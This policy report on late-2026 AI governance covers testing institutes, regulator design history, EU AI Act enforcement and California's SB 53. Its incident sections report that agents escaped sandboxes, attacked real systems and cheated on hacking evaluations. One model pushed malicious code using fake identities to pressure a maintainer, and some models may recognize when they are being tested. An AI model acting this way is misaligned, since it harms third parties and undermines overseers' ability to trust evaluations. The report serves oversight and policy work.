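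The most far-reaching change may be a clause that the government proposed for the cyber bill in October. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refuse. The bill would reach developers through the essential services that use their models. For example, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

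On 6 December, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new law on frontier AI because it could cut Britain off from the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The risk is real for a country that depends on foreign developers, but it applies to any British body that gives a developer orders, including an existing one given a new power under the cyber bill. Voluntary access isn't secure either. Narayan's statement describes weeks of talks with companies and the US government to keep it.

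There is little evidence on how much regulation reduces access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a frontier AI law and the UK does not, yet the difference is only four percentage points. The figures also cover releases to customers, and government testers may get more or less access.

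### How institutions change

Britain's habit of adding to old arrangements is common. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways institutions change. Which one is likely depends on how easily opponents can block reform and how much room the existing rules leave for interpretation.

| Kind of change | What happens | When it is likely | Example from AI |
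|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Reformers add new rules or bodies beside the old ones | Opponents can block repeal; rules leave little room | Britain adds AISI beside its sector regulators |
| Conversion | Officials turn an existing body or rule to a new purpose | Opponents are weak; rules leave much room | The US government repurposes its AI Safety Institute |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while their effects change | Opponents can block reform; rules leave much room | Older sector rules meet AI agents that act alone |
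| Displacement | New rules or bodies replace the old ones | Opponents are weak; rules leave little room | President Trump rescinds the Biden administration's AI order and issues his own |

Layering meets little political resistance because no existing body has to give anything up, but responsibilities accumulate and overlap until firms and officials can no longer say who decides. Conversion is faster, but a later government can convert the body again just as easily. Drift is easy to miss because nobody announces it.

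A quick addition may also last longer than its makers expect. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that early design choices can create path dependence, in which each step makes it harder to change direction. For example, a government that makes AISI the centre of its AI policy will find it harder to set up a regulator later if people have come to value the institute's friendly relations with developers.

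Timing also matters. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major reform becomes possible when people see a condition as a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window and observed that it usually closes soon. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can open such a window. These are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policy in Congress, in part because earthquake scientists and engineers were organized and had proposals ready.

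By this account, Britain in late 2026 had a problem and several proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry into AI security risks in October after testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The politics were less favourable, because ministers worried more about losing access to models than about the gaps in the law.

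### Splitting regulators with two missions

American governments have twice broken up a safety regulator because it had a second mission. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's safety researchers testified that they doubted its criteria. Critics concluded that the AEC lacked independence and that its promotional work weakened its regulation.

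Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and energy research to a separate agency. Safety was one reason for the change. Another was that the Nixon administration wanted an agency to develop new energy sources after the 1973 oil embargo, so an energy shortage helped make a safety reform possible.

The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that other operators learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC could not ensure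 acceptable safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It also found traces in the NRC of the AEC's old commitment to promoting nuclear power.

The 1974 split removed a conflict from the law, and few people have since proposed reversing it. But it did not improve how warnings were passed from one plant to the next. That improved after the 1979 accident, partly through a body that the industry set up. The later safety record of American nuclear power therefore owes something to the 1974 reform, but also a good deal to changes made after an accident that the reform had not prevented.

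The second case was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill that lasted 87 days. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the MMS on 19 May, while oil was still flowing. The diagnosis was again a conflict of missions, along with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve its industry. Capture was easy to believe because an inspector general had found in 2008 that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies.

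Salazar's order gave leasing, safety and revenue to three separate offices, and the department completed the change in October 2011. In early 2011 a presidential commission had also found that MMS staff lacked the resources and technical training to keep up with deepwater drilling. Reorganization could not fix that without money and recruitment. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

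The case for blaming conflicting missions was weaker for the MMS than for the AEC. The MMS already had a separate division for collecting revenue, so revenue collection had less to do with everyday safety decisions than the public debate assumed. In *Captured by Disaster?* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argued that regulatory capture does not explain the agency's record well, because its emphasis on production reflected what elected politicians had long asked of it. If he is right, a separate safety bureau would face the same political demands.

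### Two answers to new biology

In the 1970s biologists had a new technique whose dangers nobody could yet measure, a problem closer to that of frontier AI. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No public body had the job of judging whether the resulting microbes were dangerous. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. It first met in February 1975, just after a conference at Asilomar in California where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

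The NIH guidelines of 1976 prohibited some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Institutions had to form local biosafety committees. The NIH could withdraw funding from those that broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies, which mostly complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

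This arrangement was quick to set up and easy to revise. As experiments failed to produce the hazards scientists had feared, the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, without waiting for Congress. A statute with fixed containment levels might have kept laboratories under unnecessary rules for years. But the committee may have succeeded mainly because the technique turned out to be safer than expected. The case shows that a funder can loosen rules quickly, but it provides little evidence on whether the funder would have tightened them against its own grantees.

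The committee's later work on gene therapy is a less encouraging example. In the 1980s it took on the review of human gene therapy trials, a change Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager, died in one of these trials in September 1999. The NIH then asked researchers who were using the same type of virus for their records, and learned that they had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal power over the trials, had received more of the reports. In 2019 the NIH stopped using the committee to review individual gene therapy trials and left that work to the FDA.

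Britain created a new body to regulate fertility treatment. When the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, no existing agency had a mandate over human embryos outside the womb. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory licensing authority. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened in August 1991. It licenses and inspects clinics and research laboratories, and doing licensable work without a licence is a crime. Parliament settled the most disputed moral question itself by forbidding researchers to keep embryos for more than 14 days. The Act also bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA, so that the professions do not regulate themselves.

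The HFEA has lasted. Parliament has extended its work several times, for example in 2015 to a technique that uses a donor's mitochondria to prevent inherited disease. In 2013 the government dropped a plan to abolish the authority and divide its functions among other regulators. But drift has affected it too. In 2023 the HFEA asked for a new law, partly because it could not fine clinics that sold unproven extra treatments and had few other ways to deal with them.

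The HFEA is probably the best of the four examples for supporters of a dedicated AI regulator, but it took 13 years to arrive. In the meantime, clinics had some oversight from a voluntary licensing body that the Medical Research Council and a doctors' college set up in 1985. The HFEA also regulates clinics and laboratories in Britain, which cannot easily move their patients abroad. A British AI regulator would have far less power over a developer in California.

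### Acting before the diagnosis is certain

In their chapter *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012), Carrigan and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese warn against the kind of reasoning that preceded the break-up of the MMS. After a disaster, politicians tend to assume that the regulator failed, choose an explanation that fits the event and adopt a remedy before anyone has tested the explanation. Reorganization appeals to them because it is visible and a minister can order it at once. But disasters are rare, so they reveal little about how a regulator usually performs, and a reform based on one can disrupt work that was going well.

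Salazar's order fits the warning, since he signed it eight months before the presidential commission published its findings. But the episode also supports acting quickly. In July 2010, two weeks after engineers had stopped the leak, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have written the break-up into law and tightened safety rules, but the Senate never passed it. As Kingdon's account predicts, reformers who wait for a complete diagnosis may find that the window has closed and they lack the votes to act on it.

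The HFEA's history suggests that it is sometimes possible to wait for a new body. Six years passed between the Warnock report and the Act, but the proposal for a regulator survived because embryo research remained controversial and opponents kept trying to ban it. Supporters of the research wanted a regulator partly to prevent a ban. A technical gap in a reporting law is unlikely to hold attention for that long.

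Governments can reduce the conflict between acting quickly and first finding out what went wrong by asking how much each measure depends on the diagnosis. After the July 2026 breach, a duty to report when an AI agent attacks someone else's system would have been useful under almost any explanation of what went wrong at OpenAI. Whether an AI regulator should be independent or part of a department depends much more on which failure a government is trying to correct. Legislators could pass measures like the reporting duty while the public is paying attention, and give those that depend more on the diagnosis an expiry date or a review after a proper investigation. Temporary measures could still become permanent through path dependence, so the law should require a deliberate decision to renew them.

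### When each choice is stronger

Changing an existing body is better when it already has authority over the firm that creates the risk and lacks only staff, money or one specific power. A bank's use of AI to approve loans is one such case, because the financial regulator knows the business, has inspectors and can already impose penalties. Changing an existing body is also better when the danger is close, because a new agency may take years to open, and when knowledge of the hazard is changing so fast that rules will need frequent revision.

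The case for a new body is stronger when no existing body has authority over the people who create the risk, or when the only one with authority has another mission that gives it a reason to overlook the risk. Scarce expertise also favors a new body, unless a central team can lend its specialists to several regulators. But the legislature also has to give the new body powers and staff. Both the NRC and the offshore safety bureau began with their predecessors' staff and much of their rulebooks, and inherited some of their weaknesses.

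For frontier AI, these conditions mostly favour having sector regulators deal with uses and a dedicated body deal with developers. Placing that body in the Commerce Department, as the three US bills propose, would recreate some of the conflict that Congress removed from the AEC in 1974, because the department mainly promotes American business. A protected budget and a director whom the commerce secretary cannot easily dismiss would reduce that problem.

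Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to review their existing authorities to find where they need new ones. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to begin such a review in 2023. In their reviews, countries without frontier developers also have to consider whether a developer would obey a new regulator or withhold its models. Reynolds's objection is strongest against a country that acts alone, and would be much weaker if several large markets adopted similar requirements together.

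## What can a government testing institute do without legal powers?

Testing institutes let governments learn about frontier models without first passing a law. Britain created the first one. It set up a taskforce in April 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise to provide models for testing before release, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States soon followed, and an international network of such bodies now has ten members.

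### From access to publication

The process usually begins with an access agreement. In August 2024, for example, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. What testers can learn depends on the access they get. Testing the product that customers will use shows how well its safeguards work. If the developer also lets testers switch off some safeguards, they can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Developers have given AISI this access.

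Testers don't need an agreement when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run it. AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The institute then runs its tests. Some are automated, while in others experts try to make the model misbehave or measure how much it would help a person carry out a harmful task. Testers have limited time before release. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when allowed more computation, so a test that is rushed or uses little computation may underestimate a model. Tests after release examine the real product, but people may already be misusing it. Developers also keep changing their products, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

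Testers normally give their findings to the developer in private, since publishing a way around a safeguard before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. The developer decides whether to fix the problem, restrict the model or release it anyway. AISI doesn't certify models as safe.

Finally, the institute publishes its results or withholds them. The British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. They had tested both models before release but published the reports after the models were on sale, so outsiders could not use the reports to argue for a delay.

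Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, fix a flaw or postpone a release. Each can choose its tests, warn ministers and security agencies, and publish what its agreements and its department allow. AISI does not want to become a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes its role as contributing expertise to practices that could later become formal standards. Some bills in Congress would give the American institute the power to license private verifiers.

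### AISI and CAISSI

The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The comparison below draws on AISI's publications, Kore and Dhawan's history, and a November 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on AI risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Voluntary testing, mainly for national security risks, and work on standards |
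| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through the standards agency NIST |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million, judging by the AP's comparison | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, an old figure | "Tiny", according to the AP, which gives no number |
| Access | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary; the White House wants US tests to come first |
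| Publications | Nine posts on its website between 4 August and 26 October 2026 | Has stopped publishing its research |
| Earlier names | Foundation Model Taskforce, AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute, Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In Britain the change also narrowed the institute's mandate. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that this could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. A narrower mandate helps a small expert body concentrate, but another body then has to cover what it leaves out.

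The United States has most of the leading developers but spends about one-eighth as much on its institute as Britain does. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests doesn't seem to want it weak.

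The center has begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second reading has some support, because the White House can influence releases in a way that a small division of the Commerce Department cannot. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases, and the report does not link the request to CAISI's tests. But if a test found something alarming, a White House request might be the quickest way to act on it.

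As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has gained influence or lost independence. If it told the White House that a model was dangerous and the model was released anyway, the public would have no way of knowing. Publishing even short summaries after each model release would make it much easier to believe that CAISI has gained influence.

### The July 2026 test

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been giving AI agents a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs an agent also acted against real people or organizations on the internet.

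AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

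AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment earlier that month. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common in such tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

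Mistakes in the instructions also contributed. In some runs they implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards other routes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same behaviour occurred in some runs with correct instructions. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI had already published a finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but the finding was a reason to expect agents to look for routes that the testers had not intended.

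AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations for AISI. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

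Anthropic was similarly critical of its own model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations differ on why newer models did better. The models may have been trained better, or they may more readily recognize a test, in which case good results would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. A government without its own testers would have only the developer's answer.

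### Who should oversee the tester?

After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests without an order from any outside body. It also chose what to change and decided when to restart. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and new checks on test design. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped with this work, and by 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing.

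AISI behaved responsibly, as far as outsiders can tell. It disclosed the incident quickly, contacted the affected parties and described its own errors in detail. But under a less open director, the public might not have learned of the incident.

AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. METR knows the subject well and is not part of the government, but it belongs to the same small field and tests models for the same developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 names METR as an external tester. Evaluators who share a habit, such as leaving internet access on, may not think to question it. METR also has no power to stop a government test.

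Britain has dealt with a similar problem in research on animal diseases. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey and infected nearby farms. The environment department licensed and inspected work with the virus and was also a major funder of research at the site. A review led by Bill Callaghan recommended separating these roles, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, took over the inspections.

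As with Pirbright, the department that funds AISI also answers for its mistakes. A parliamentary committee can question AISI's director but cannot inspect a test system. The NCSC has the skill to inspect one, but it would be reviewing safeguards it helped to build. A separate inspector would be better for the few tests that combine live internet access with disabled safeguards. Inspecting every test would cause delays that would be hard to accommodate when new models appear every few months.

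Private testers create the same risk. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests that one outside partner had built for it. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An oversight rule limited to public institutes would not have applied to any of the four incidents.

### Has testing changed a release?

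Testing institutes have had their clearest successes in finding specific flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, although the product was already on sale.

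AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to its parent department's annual report, as cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). This is good evidence that the testers find problems developers have missed or not yet fixed, but it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or how many the developers fixed before release.

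Testing can also change a developer's estimate of risk without changing its decision to release a model. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests, which probably include AISI's. Anthropic still released the model, limiting direct access to vetted users and offering the general public a version with stronger safeguards.

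Some releases have been more cautious for other reasons. Anthropic limited its earlier Mythos model to a few partners, and AISI's tests found that the model was much better at multi-step cyberattacks than its predecessors. The results support Anthropic's decision, but there is no public evidence that they prompted it. The request to restrict GPT-5.6 came from the White House.

None of these cases shows that an institute's findings stopped or delayed a release. Such cases may exist, since a developer could postpone a launch after a bad private report without explaining why. The public evidence indicates only that voluntary testing gets flaws fixed when the fix is cheap and the developer wants it. It is unknown whether it would work if the fix meant giving up a profitable release.

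### The price of voluntary access

Critics of the voluntary model argue that an institute that needs developers' goodwill will avoid offending them. Defenders reply that goodwill gave AISI access that no other public body had, years before any law could have required it. Their reply has considerable merit. In 2023 Britain had little leverage over American companies, yet AISI was soon testing their models before release, and later tested them with safeguards disabled.

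AISI also seems willing to publish findings that reflect badly on developers. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Its account of the July test was embarrassing for both Anthropic and AISI. Outsiders cannot see what AISI leaves out, but an institute mainly trying to please developers would probably not have published either report.

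The defence is weaker on access. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September, and two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

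The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report of the 11th cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

The episode suggests that AISI's dependence on the developers, which critics have worried about, is only part of the problem. The developers also have to consider their own government, and a British institute has no influence over that relationship. A British law requiring access might not have helped, since the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from the British and US governments.

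AISI's dependence on voluntary early access seems to have affected British policy more than its findings did. The arrangement was supposed to inform decisions about regulation, but by December it had become a reason not to regulate, because officials feared losing that access. This drawback grows as the access becomes more valuable.

An institute can depend less on developers by doing more work that needs nobody's permission. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes an international body, independent of developers, that would use public information to look for AI systems operating outside human control. Testing institutes would help it obtain data that companies keep private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support British testing firms and develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already has users in several other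 national institutes. Such work would keep AISI useful if developers shut it out again, but it could not replace early access to closed models, which are usually the most capable.

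## What does a regulator with legal powers add?

A regulator with legal powers can insist on seeing a model. AISI, the British institute, could not do so when Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without giving the institute access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to order developers to open their models to its evaluators, to keep a model off the EU market and to impose fines. California's law SB 53 instead leaves large developers to write and publish their own safety rules, and lets the state penalize developers that break them.

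### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Their strictest duties concern models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause serious harm across much of the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

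The Act describes these duties briefly and in general terms, so in 2025 a group of independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to spell them out. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the AI Office on each model it releases. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. According to Lawfare, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta is the best-known company that has not. Meta has the same legal duties, but it must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

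### From a question to a fine

The AI Office normally starts with written questions. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the Act lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of 20 July 2026, lets the Commission's evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that knows the tests could train a model to pass them.

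AISI has to negotiate for each of these things, and until August the AI Office did too. When access is voluntary, developers can choose who tests their models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had meanwhile offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

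If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. *Article 93* also lets the Commission withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its sale. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act and sees a risk of serious damage.

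Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a reply. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The same cap applies whether a developer broke a duty, withheld information, refused access or ignored an order. The Act sets no lower cap for these developers, although Lawfare gives one of 1% for refusing information or access.

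This process could be slow, judging by the Commission's record with social media. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier developer would have replaced its models several times in that period. Fines may still deter other companies, but only binding commitments and emergency restrictions are likely to affect a model while people are using it.

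### The scientific panel

The Act also gives outside experts a formal way to warn the regulator. The European Commission has appointed 60 of them to a scientific panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for renewable two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. These conditions include high capability as well as computing power, so the Commission can extend the strictest duties to a model below the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, which partly addresses the pacing problem.

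*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* makes it fairly hard for the panel to issue alerts. A majority of all members must agree, which means 31 people if every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting when it considers the alert complete, and it can close the alert without doing anything. Members who want documents from a developer need the support of a third of the panel and the agreement of the AI Office. The panel will therefore probably depend on public information, or on what the Office chooses to share, to first suspect that something is wrong.

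On 9 October 2026, almost three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

The Commission's first requests for information cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation, Stanciuc reported.

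Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a legal question about Article 2(8), the AI Act's research exemption. The exemption covers research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market, so a natural reading of the text supports lawyers who doubt the Commission's case.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. The first is that the exclusion ends when the model goes on the market. Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, so this answer may depend largely on whether EU customers could already use Sol when the test began. The second is that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal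 research. A developer might reply that this duty also begins only when it markets the model.

A third argument, that the test took place "in real world conditions" because Hugging Face is part of the real world, is weaker than it looks. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover such testing, but the Act defines it as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

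Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system for its own staff, or once staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. That argument would help the Commission apply the Act to a model that writes code for its developer's engineers, but would help less with a model that is still being tested and not yet in use.

The companies might also point out that the breaches happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission could avoid these questions by accepting binding commitments on how the two companies contain their agents. Users would probably get better safeguards sooner, but the scope of the exclusion would still be unsettled when the next agent escapes.

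### California's alternative

SB 53 followed a failed attempt at stricter regulation. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and have outside auditors check their compliance. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It also recommended combining computing thresholds with other criteria. Wiener used much of this advice in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

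The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law would not cover a company that kept all its models below the computing threshold, however capable those models were. The state's technology department recommends updates to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

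A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades control. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. If the company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators.

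The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. The developer sends confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Governments rarely get such regular information about models that nobody outside the company can test. But the developer writes the summaries and decides how to carry out the underlying assessments.

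Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reported the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

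The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and far smaller than the potential EU fine for Alphabet, so the law probably threatens a company's reputation more than its finances.

### Holding companies to their own words

This design spares the state from having to decide which safety measures are best while researchers still disagree about them, and it lets a company improve its methods without asking a regulator first. It also turns voluntary promises, which a company could once drop without telling anyone, into legal obligations.

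The disadvantage is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but does not say how much risk is too much. A regulator can order a company to follow a clear rule, but if the wording is unclear, the company that wrote it has the first chance to explain what it means. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

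Checking compliance is difficult too, because SB 53 gives no state body the right to test a model or station inspectors at a developer. Officials can compare a company's framework with its later reports, but they cannot easily check either against the model.

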